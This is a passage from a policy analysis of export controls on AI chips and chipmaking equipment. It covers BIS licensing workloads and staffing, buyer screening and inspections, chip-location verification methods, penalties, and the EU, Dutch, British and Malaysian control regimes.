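Software could provide those updates automatically. The $3.5 million that BIS requested for fiscal 2025 to begin modernising its systems is less than a third of the cost of the 38 engineers. But government software projects can run late, and a faster system doesn't help if the application waits in a queue for one person's approval.

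Hiring specialists costs more and takes longer. The 2027 request is about $308,000 per position. At the 2023 rate of 174 applications per position, 38 people working only on licences could handle about 6,600 a year, more than the estimated queue. They would not reach that rate immediately, and BIS competes with chip companies for the same engineers. Keeping experienced officers is probably cheaper than replacing them. The person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they worked, so the leadership may not see their departure as a loss.

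BIS could also get technical help from industry without adding to its payroll. Its six technical advisory committees used to meet regularly, but Zheng reports that BIS has cut back most of this contact since 2025, except with the committee on emerging technology. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Advisers from chip companies have an interest in looser controls, so officials should be cautious about their policy advice, but these advisers can still explain what a new product does. Contact with BIS also helps companies understand the rules, which makes them less likely to submit incomplete applications.

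Fees would give BIS income that rises with its workload. At 2025 volumes, a charge of about $384 per application would pay for all 38 engineers. That amount is trivial for a company selling $50 million of servers but a nuisance for one selling a $900 instrument, so a sensible scheme would exempt small orders. Congress would first have to repeal the ban on charging for licences. It would also have to accept that an agency funded by application fees has a reason to require more applications and loses money when it creates a useful exception.

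Before choosing among these options, BIS needs to know how its staff spend their time. It last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, when it measured the frequency and duration of its tasks and recommended staffing for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS couldn't say what had happened to it because the employees involved had left. BIS produced another assessment in March 2024 and said it had used a staffing model, but the material it gave GAO didn't include the model. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to make a new long-term plan.

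BIS officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discourage them from forecasting more than a year ahead. Events in 2025 and 2026 support their claim that budgets are unpredictable, but an agency that might receive anywhere from $211 million to $303 million has more reason to plan for a range of funding levels.

Officials can make a basic estimate of the staff they need by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the hours each takes, adding up the results and dividing by the hours an officer can work in a year. In an invented example, BIS receives 25,000 routine applications needing 4 hours each, 5,000 harder ones needing 16, and 500 for AI data centres needing 80. The total is 220,000 hours. If each officer has 1,500 working hours a year after leave and training, BIS needs 147 officers.

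The five hypothetical countries in the section on licensing tiers would add 1,300 applications. That would raise the number of applications by about 4 percent but the work by 47 percent, and BIS would need 69 more officers if each data-centre application takes 80 hours. If each takes 20 hours, BIS would need only 17 more. To find out which estimate is closer, BIS could ask its officers to record their hours on a few hundred applications over the next three months, when the first applications under the November rule will be arriving.

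## Screening buyers and checking exports with few inspectors

Most of the evidence in a license application comes from the exporter and the buyer. BIS can test it mainly by comparing the names with lists of known risks or by sending someone to inspect the site. Checking a name takes almost no effort, but a buyer can trade under a new one. Buyers would find it harder to deceive an inspector in person, but BIS has only 25 enforcement officials abroad.

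### Screening by name

Exporters screen buyers against several government lists, and the Entity List is the most important for AI hardware. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies to the list by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the paperwork for such a request takes 15 hours.

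BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, or nearly two per working day, according to Senator Warren's July 2026 letter to Commerce (Senate Banking Committee). Miller & Chevalier count 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. Warren's letter says there were none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. It also cites a Reuters report that the government had held back more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, which, if correct, means BIS had plenty of candidates to add.

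Even at the 2023 pace, naming companies one at a time is slow. Officials have to gather evidence and persuade other departments, while the owner of a listed company can register a new one in days. A listed buyer can also use another name. Cadence sold its chip-design software to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS described as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the list, but a search for the customer's name would not necessarily have found the university's entry. BIS penalised Cadence because the company had "reason to know" who the customer was.

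A company can also stay off the Entity List long after an investigation begins. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026. BIS may have held back to protect the criminal case, but Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, and other sellers had no public listing to warn them.

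### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to close part of this gap on 30 September 2025. Until then, a listing applied only to the companies and addresses it named. Under the affiliates rule, it also applied to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of the Treasury's sanctions list, and it added their holdings together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a Malaysian chip-packaging firm and another owned 20 percent, exporters would need the same licence to supply the firm as to supply its owners.

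One vote by the committee could thus cover dozens of subsidiaries, including ones that don't exist yet. But the rule required exporters to find them by learning who owned each buyer and who owned those owners. If 300 exporters supply the same distributor and each spends three hours tracing its ownership, they spend 900 hours on a question that BIS could answer once and publish. A listed owner can also easily get under the threshold by selling shares until it holds 49 percent.

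The rule applied for about six weeks. BIS suspended it in November 2025 in response to trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns on 11 January 2027. Companies have little reason to pay for ownership data when the requirement depends on trade talks.

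The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because a Chinese parent company already triggers a licence requirement for them. It leaves a wider gap for less tightly controlled items, such as some chipmaking parts and design software.

### What 25 officials can check

In fiscal 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,620. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. If it had as many in fiscal 2025, each made about 65 checks, or one every three and a half working days, and covered nearly three countries on average. At that rate, the 65 officials he wants would make about 4,200 checks a year.

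Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, roughly one for every 565 licence applications that BIS processed in calendar 2025. A visit after shipment can show that goods are missing, but it comes too late to stop the export. Moving 200 visits from after shipment to before it would raise the number of early checks from 54 to 254 and reduce the later ones by about 11 percent. The applicants concerned would wait longer, so BIS would do best to use the extra visits for large orders from buyers it doesn't know.

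### How many sites to visit

Inspectors usually choose sites that look suspicious, which finds more violations per visit but doesn't show how common diversion is. For that they need a random sample. If a share *p* of sites has diverted goods, the chance that *n* random visits miss all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

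| Share of sites with diverted goods | Visits needed | Years of work for one official |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 59 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 299 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 46 |

The last column assumes 65 visits a year. The formula also assumes many more sites than visits. In a country with only 100 sites, five of them with diverted goods, 45 visits would be enough instead of 59.

These figures assume that a visit always reveals any past diversion. If inspectors notice diversion only half the time, they need 119 visits instead of 59 to find a case when 5 percent of sites have diverted goods. Improving inspections can therefore help as much as adding inspectors.

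Finding one case is also much easier than measuring the rate. To estimate a rate of about 5 percent to within two percentage points, inspectors would need roughly 456 random visits, about a quarter as many as the 1,786 checks BIS made after shipment in fiscal 2025.

The same arithmetic applies to checking servers inside a building. If the Malaysian operator in the earlier example had quietly sold 10 of its 200 servers, an inspector would have to look for 51 of the 200, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector has to choose them from a list of serial numbers, because a sample taken from the racks would include only servers that are still there.

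Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS often lacks a list of what a site should hold. Its licence and shipping records show total past deliveries but not what should be there today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Validated data centres must keep these logs and report twice a year. BIS could make the same duty a condition of large licences, which would add little work for officials and make every later visit more useful.

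### Checking without travelling

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. The effectiveness ratings in this table are their judgements, since nobody has tested the methods against each other. They also say who could carry out each check. The second column is based on the assumption that this party, or whoever hires it, pays for the check.

| Method | Who pays | What it detects | Maturity | Effectiveness |
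|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Exporter or BIS | Shipments that don't match the licence | Relatively established | Low |
| Site visits | BIS, or an auditor's client | Missing equipment | Established | High |
| Video inspection | BIS or an auditor's client, and the site | Missing equipment | Relatively established | Medium |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | BIS and the chips' owner | Chips no longer in the country | Novel | High |
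| Signal delay | Chipmaker | Chips running far from their declared location | Novel | High |
| Customer checks | Exporter | Hidden owners and front companies, before the sale | Established | Medium |
| Audits of rented computing | Cloud provider | Customers that rent more than a limit | Novel | Medium |

Document checks are cheap, and software can do much of the comparison, but the checks work best for direct sales. Nvidia also sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world, and each resale makes the chips harder to trace. An American supplier is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless it knew of the planned diversion. But it must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, so it can't protect itself by refusing to look.

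Customer checks happen earlier, while the seller can still refuse the order. Exporters already collect names, addresses and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also use commercial databases to trace owners and directors in high-risk cases. BIS already requires extra checks of this kind for H200 licences. The databases can miss a well-hidden owner, and the result of a check can be out of date a month after the sale.

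An official in Washington can inspect a site in Johor by video instead of flying there. The site can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera and follow the official's instructions. But the people under inspection control the building, and AI can now generate convincing live footage, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unpredictable requests and using cameras that cryptographically prove which device made the recording.

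A more basic limit is that inspections of declared sites can miss activity at undeclared ones. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere in the country.

Measuring signal delay is the most promising way to save staff time. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which answers with a cryptographic key unique to it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds.

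A slow answer is harder to interpret, because a congested network delays honest operators too. The method also can't locate a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to falsify the result, so their "high" rating seems generous for a system that hasn't been tested on uncooperative users.

Researchers have built a rough prototype of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The annual server cost would pay for between 5 and 26 people at the average cost per post in BIS's 2027 enforcement request. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require some form of location verification on exported AI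 chips.

Random return requests need no new technology. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have to send it to an American embassy or trade office within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One study they cite found a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year.

That seems right for a worldwide sample, in which 299 requests would probably reveal a diversion rate of 1 percent. It's less convincing for a single site. BIS would have to recall 58 of the Malaysian operator's 1,600 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 80 were missing, and 58 is about eight times as many as the operator would normally replace in a year.

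The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese-owned customers made audits of rented computing more urgent. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding up all the operations a customer has run, but the November limit applies to processing capacity, so auditors would need to know how many chips each customer could use at once. Cloud companies would also have to share some customer data, or a customer could divide its rentals among them to stay under the limit.

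### Using the methods together

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay to screen all sites and saving visits for those with suspicious results. In an invented example, 1,000 data centres hold controlled chips and 20 of them have diverted some. Signal delay correctly flags 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. If a visit always reveals whether chips were diverted, inspectors who visit all 64 flagged sites find 15 cases. The same number of random visits would find one or two.

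One official could make those 64 visits in a year. But five cases remain among the 936 sites that passed, and inspectors would need to visit about 420 of those sites at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Those five may matter most if they belong to the most skilful smugglers. BIS should therefore keep some visits for sites that look clean, though it has too few inspectors to make many.

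### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose giving much of this work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such system exists yet. Auditors could review customer checks, watch video inspections and visit sites, and those with local staff could read company registers that an official in Washington can't. The number of inspections could then grow with trade instead of with BIS's budget.

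An auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to keep that company happy. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. The census may be accurate, but the firm has this incentive because Megaspeed is its client.

BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors from a list and fixing their fees, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. BIS officers could repeat a random sample of each audit firm's inspections. If one in twenty of a firm's reports is wrong, 59 repeat visits give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad report. Those visits would take one official nearly a year for each audit firm, so BIS could supervise a few large firms much more easily than dozens of small ones. Officials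 would also need to give auditors shipping records that the government normally keeps confidential.

### Do penalties deter?

Inspections may also deter companies that BIS never visits from breaking the rules, because those companies also risk punishment. Kessler told Congress that too many businesses used to treat export penalties as a cost of doing business, but that this had changed "dramatically". His main evidence is that BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

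The Cadence settlement accounts for much of that rise. Without it, administrative penalties for 2025 come to about $13 million, compared with $10 million in 2024. Cadence's combined civil and criminal penalties were $140 million, or 43 percent of the overall 2025 total if BIS counted all of it. The remaining $184 million is still more than eleven times the overall total for 2024, and most of that increase came from criminal cases.

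The 2026 figures depend even more on one case. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that it re-exported from South Korea without a licence, and Bosch about $36 million over sales to Huawei. Together, the two penalties are more than two and a half times the administrative total for 2025. Penalties also come late. The Bosch case was based on a rule from 2020, so a year's total reflects past violations more than companies' current behaviour.

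These fines probably deter large manufacturers. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. If a company earns a 30 percent profit on an illegal sale and would face a fine of that size if caught, it loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 15 percent. Both cases also involved mistakes by compliance staff. Applied Materials' staff used the wrong legal test, and BIS found that Bosch's small American export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule. Other manufacturers now have good reason to spend more on compliance.

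Fining a front company with no assets does little to deter its owners, so deterrence depends on arresting them. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, but BIS's criminal cases cover far more than technology. Its fiscal 2025 convictions include people who sent guns to Mexico and one who filed false export papers for a stolen-car operation. The joint statement on Megaspeed reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

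The largest of those cases involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. One of the other two men, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

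The penalties BIS reported for 2025 total about 13 percent of the value of the servers in this one alleged scheme. The prosecution shows that investigators can build a very large case, but not how many other schemes they have missed or whether the 2025 fines would have deterred these defendants.

BIS could test its claim about deterrence by checking a random sample of sites every year. If diversion fell from 5 percent of sites to 2.5 percent, inspectors would need about 900 random visits in each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. That is half the post-shipment checks BIS now makes, which is too many to take from suspicious cases. If BIS had 65 officials abroad, 900 visits would be about a fifth of its checks.

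## Running controls from a small licensing office

Few governments could make 900 random inspections a year, or even 90. The 27 EU countries together had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering dual-use controls in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That averages about 15 per country, while BIS has 218 posts in its licensing arm alone.

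An office with 15 people can't have an expert on each of the more than 1,800 items on the European control list. It has to rely on other governments' lists, decisions and software, and it leaves much of the checking to exporters.

### One list and 27 licensing offices

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) gives every member state the same control list, Annex I, but leaves licensing to national offices. A company applies in the country where it is established, and the licence covers exports from anywhere in the EU. Each country sets its own deadline for decisions, and the Commission's annual report has no average waiting time to compare with BIS's 62 days.

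An individual authorisation covers one exporter and one buyer. A global authorisation lets one exporter make many shipments, often of several items to several countries. To get one, the exporter needs an internal compliance programme, which is a set of written procedures for classifying goods and screening customers. A general authorisation is open to any exporter that meets its published conditions, much like an American licence exception.

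| Type, in 2024 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| EU general authorisations | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general authorisations | 23,406 | €1 billion |
| Individual authorisations | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global and other authorisations | 2,127 | €36.5 billion for global ones |

Global authorisations made up 47 percent of authorisations by value but less than 2 percent by number. Under a global authorisation, officials review a large exporter's procedures once and then let it ship repeatedly. BIS does the same with validated end users, except that the buyer qualifies instead of the seller.

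The EU has eight general authorisations, for purposes such as exports after repair and technology transfers within a company. EU001, which covers most listed items going to ten countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, accounts for nearly all recorded use. If every use of EU001 had needed an individual licence, national offices would have had nearly six times as many individual cases. Some of those exporters would have obtained global authorisations instead, so the real saving is smaller.

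The EU licensing offices issued about 45 individual authorisations per staff member, while BIS processed about 174 applications per position in fiscal 2023. This doesn't show that European officials work more slowly, because the two staff counts may cover different jobs, and each of the 27 offices has to interpret the list, answer exporters and attend EU meetings however few applications it receives.

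Under general authorisations, officials have to check exporters after the export. Member states reported 1,353 compliance audits in 2024, about one for every nine exporters using EU general authorisations, though auditors also visited other companies. They reported 144 penalties and 270 infringements, up from 192 infringements the year before. The increase could reflect more violations or better detection.

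The countries also share software. Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and the Walloon region of Belgium used the Commission's electronic licensing system in 2024. It can connect to national customs systems, so a customs officer can check a licence that another country issued. A small office that joins saves the cost of building its own system, but has to wait for the Commission to make any changes the office wants.

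### Controlling items outside the common list

Under the catch-all in Article 4, a national office can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an item that isn't in Annex I if the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for weapons exported illegally. This works like an American "is informed" letter. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it, and the office then decides whether to require a licence.

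Fifteen member states, and Belgium in part, also require a licence if the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands do not. Among small countries, Latvia and Luxembourg use this suspicion test, but Malta and Cyprus do not. The test catches more doubtful sales but also brings in applications from cautious exporters with harmless customers.

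Article 9 lets an EU member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes the national lists, and under Article 10 other member states can then require licences for the items on them. The July 2026 compilation contained lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment and the Finnish one on AI chips and computers, while Spain's covers several fields, including quantum computers.

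A borrowed list doesn't automatically bind exporters in the borrowing country. *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that the national office informs the exporter that it must apply for a licence. Suppose a Czech company plans to export an inspection tool that is on the Dutch list but not in Annex I. Article 10 saves officials in Prague the technical work of drafting their own entry, but it does little to help them find out about the sale, which they have to do before the tool leaves.

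### How AI chips reached the European list

Annex I mainly follows the multilateral control arrangements, in which one participant can block a change. To get around this, the Commission included items in its 2025 update that EU countries had endorsed even though the arrangements had not reached unanimity on them, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

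The updated list took effect on 15 November 2025 and included an entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16. The United States had controlled such chips for three years by then, and Finland had put them on its own list in September 2024. Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024), an unofficial English version, includes chips whose processing units have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. By the American formula, Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the Finnish entry would cover it. It would not cover the RTX 4090 gaming card, whose TPP of about 5,300 is below the Finnish threshold but above the American one of 4,800.

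Finland now has two differently worded control entries for AI chips, one national and one from the EU list. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, tells exporters to use the EU entry if it applies and the national entry if only that one does. Officials had to prepare a table matching the two lists. A country that acts before the EU has its control in place sooner, but then has to reconcile its wording with the EU list once that list covers the same items.

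The next update added more chips and chipmaking tools, including equipment for cleaning single wafers. The update reflected decisions the multilateral arrangements took in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The Commission announced it on 14 September 2026, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object. It took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB. A country that relied on Annex I alone therefore waited more than ten months for controls that its own diplomats had already accepted.

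The European Commission is considering wider changes. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted the public until 15 October on whether the Regulation still meets its aims and how to reduce the burden on companies.

### The Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, imposed its own export controls without waiting for the common list. Its first national measure covered certain advanced chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The government announced the measure to parliament on 8 March 2023, and it took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

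Buyers therefore had nearly six months to ask for early delivery. The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that affected companies needed time to adapt. The risk from long notice is smaller for lithography machines than for memory chips, because a factory can't quickly make dozens of extra machines.

The Dutch government gave one day's notice when it extended its export controls to more deep ultraviolet machines on 7 September 2024 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). It gave about eleven weeks' notice when it extended them to certain measuring and inspection tools, and said this extension covered only a very limited number of technologies (Government of the Netherlands, *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025).

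Narrow control-list entries suit the trade in chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an English translation of the rules, describes entries defined by specific technologies or performance thresholds. A few manufacturers can apply these with their own engineers, and officials can discuss a borderline machine with its maker. Each sale is also large enough to justify an individual review, whereas officials could not review every graphics card a wholesaler sells.

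The 2024 extension also meant that ASML would apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licenses to export two of its models. ASML said the extension would "harmonise the approach for issuing export licenses", according to The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*. The Netherlands took on more licensing work and in return gained the power to decide those applications.

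That power depends on American restraint. In November 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would severely restrict ASML's business in China. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The lower house of parliament decided to write to Congress directly, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes as an unusual step.

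The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended European controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Lithography machines are easier to trace than chips, so diversion may well be rare. But showing that there is none would take regular checks on where the machines are, and even that would not settle the dispute, because American legislators may also object to sales the Dutch government approved.

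### Open licences and time targets in Britain

Britain's Export Control Joint Unit brings together licensing officials from the departments responsible for trade, foreign affairs and defence. Like EU countries, Britain uses standing permissions for much of the ordinary trade. An open general export licence is available to any exporter that registers, keeps records and accepts audits. An open individual licence lets one named company make repeated shipments to approved destinations.

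After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of EU001 alongside a new open general licence. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) proposed abolishing the retained EU001 in Great Britain because the new licence had replaced it. Registered users could keep using it until 1 April 2027. EU dual-use law applies in Northern Ireland, so exporters there would still use EU001, and the same office has to run two systems.

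The change was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' copy of the updated *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The same regulations update controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, less than two weeks after the EU's update. Britain also writes some of its own entries. The UK government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* added PL9013, which includes circuits that work at extremely low temperatures.

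For standard individual licences, the unit has long aimed to decide 70 percent of applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. An office that receives 10,000 applications can meet these targets only if it takes more than 20 working days on no more than 3,000 of them, and more than 60 on no more than 100. Officials therefore can't set hundreds of difficult cases aside, as they could with a target for the average time. They could still refuse or return hard cases to meet the deadline, so an office using such targets should also publish how many applications it refuses and returns.

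Britain published its country-by-country licensing data for 2025 on 30 April 2026 (UK government, *Strategic export controls*, 2026). A small office could publish similar data at little cost if its licensing system already records each decision.

### Malaysia's permit for foreign AI chips

Unlike the Netherlands, Malaysia has the task of controlling chips that foreign companies designed and sold, and that pass through its ports or operate in its data centres. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry, MITI, imposed controls on advanced AI chips under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for unlisted items.

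MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of these chips would need a permit. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower and requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The authority decides whether the shipment can proceed, and the exporter then applies for a permit.

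A restricted activity means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. Training a commercial chatbot in China doesn't obviously qualify, and neither does building conventional weapons. *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* and *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, from the law firms Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim respectively, also describe a duty that depends on what the exporter knows or believes. Officials may in practice ask every exporter for a permit, as the announcement suggests, but an exporter who disagreed could cite the directive.

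MITI copied the American performance thresholds almost exactly, including the exemption for weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Its officials therefore did not have to devise their own measure, and exporters can reuse their existing classifications. But copying the thresholds also reproduced the gap that Nvidia had used for the H20, which falls below every threshold in the Malaysian directive. The United States had closed that gap three months before the directive by sending Nvidia a letter, so an office copying the published list would have missed the change.

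The directive requires permit applicants to attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification. A Malaysian official can compare these papers with the invoice, the data sheet and the serial numbers on the boxes, and can ask BIS whether the licence is genuine. A customs officer can open a crate and confirm that a server contains the declared chips. None of these checks requires investigating a foreign buyer, because BIS is supposed to have done that already.

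The weaknesses lie in what the papers leave out:

- Smugglers are unlikely to give notice of their own suspicions or to declare the chips correctly. The directive still helps against them, because a false declaration gives officials grounds for enforcement.
- The United States doesn't require a re-export licence for every sale. An honest exporter sending chips to an American-approved buyer in Japan may have no such document to attach, and the directive doesn't provide a substitute.
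- The directive covers chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. It does not apply when an operator keeps its servers in Johor and rents them to a Chinese company, so that control depends on the American rule of November 2026.

Malaysia could improve its checks by requiring importers to register serial numbers when controlled servers arrive. Officials could then compare the register with later export permits and with a sample of the servers in each data centre. Registration would add little work for honest operators, since they need inventories anyway. However, servers that smugglers imported under a false description would be missing from the register.

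### Training and shared refusals

Other governments can give a small office some of the knowledge it lacks. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme trains licensing and customs officers abroad. In September 2024, the EU held a seminar for licensing officials in Budapest, alongside one that its research centre runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The EU's partner programme for non-member countries held a meeting on catch-all controls in Brussels the following month. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kyrgyzstan and Serbia have expressed interest in using the European Commission's licensing software.

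A two-day course can teach an officer to recognise a suspicious invoice, but the office still needs staff to read the invoices. If an office has three licensing officers and one leaves, it loses a third of its capacity and whatever that person learned. Trainers also tend to teach their own government's approach, which may depend on laws or databases that the host country doesn't have.

A small office can draw on other countries' refusals when deciding its own cases. EU member states record licence denials in a secure shared system, and an office must consult the country that refused a licence before approving an essentially identical transaction. If Germany has refused to license a machine for a particular buyer, a Latvian official can learn this without repeating the investigation. The buyer therefore gains less by looking for a more lenient office.

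EU member states reported only 487 denials in 2024 across all dual-use goods, so most new buyers will have no denial on record. A buyer who has been refused can also return under another name or order a different item. Countries outside the EU generally can't see the denial notices. Britain has access for its work on Northern Ireland, but Malaysia would have to get such warnings through diplomatic or intelligence contacts.

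### Choosing where to spend the hours

| Choice | Main saving | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy another state's list | Technical research and drafting | The office inherits gaps and has to follow every amendment |
| Write a list | No wait for other governments | The office needs specialists, and exporters have to learn different entries |
| License each shipment | Officials can stop a sale before it happens | Many hours of review and a possible queue |
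| Require notice | Officials investigate only doubtful sales | They can miss a well-disguised one, and smugglers won't give notice |
| Rely on exporters' compliance programmes | Few reviews of individual sales | A dishonest company can write a convincing programme |
| Inspect | Direct evidence about the goods | Travel, trained staff and, abroad, another government's consent |

A hypothetical licensing office has six officers, who each work 1,500 hours a year. Other goods take up 7,000 of their 9,000 hours, leaving 2,000 for AI servers. Forty local companies make a total of 300 AI server shipments a year. If a full licence review takes 20 hours, reviewing every shipment would take 6,000 hours, three times what the office has left.

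Suppose instead that companies must notify the office of every shipment, whether or not they suspect anything. If officers spend an hour on each notice and another 20 hours on each of the most doubtful tenth, they need 900 hours. Auditing the compliance programmes of ten companies a year, at 40 hours each, would take another 400. That leaves 700 hours, enough for 35 visits to data centres inside the country at 20 hours each.

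This arrangement looks better than licensing everything, but it depends on officers choosing the right 30 notices. They could pick 25 for warning signs, such as a new company or an unusually large order, and five at random to find out what they are missing. Reliable exporters could then ship to allied countries under a general authorisation, as with EU001, which would give officers more time to check unfamiliar buyers.

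Copying another government's control list is the sensible choice for most small offices. BIS needed several attempts to set its thresholds for AI chips, and few countries have enough chip designers to improve on them. The Netherlands is an exception because its industry knows the controlled machines better than foreign officials do. An office that copies a list should also assign someone to watch for changes to the original, including controls that the other government imposes by letter.

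Relying on another government's licences is riskier than copying its thresholds. When BIS dropped its presumption of denial for H200 sales to China in January 2026, an office that only checked for an American licence would have started accepting such sales without making any decision of its own. It would also have inherited any mistakes BIS made about the buyers. The hypothetical office could independently review its ten largest orders each year, even those that already have a foreign licence. At 20 hours each, the reviews would take 200 hours, the same time as ten site visits, so the office would have to make ten fewer visits.

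## Setting the export status of technology developed with defence money

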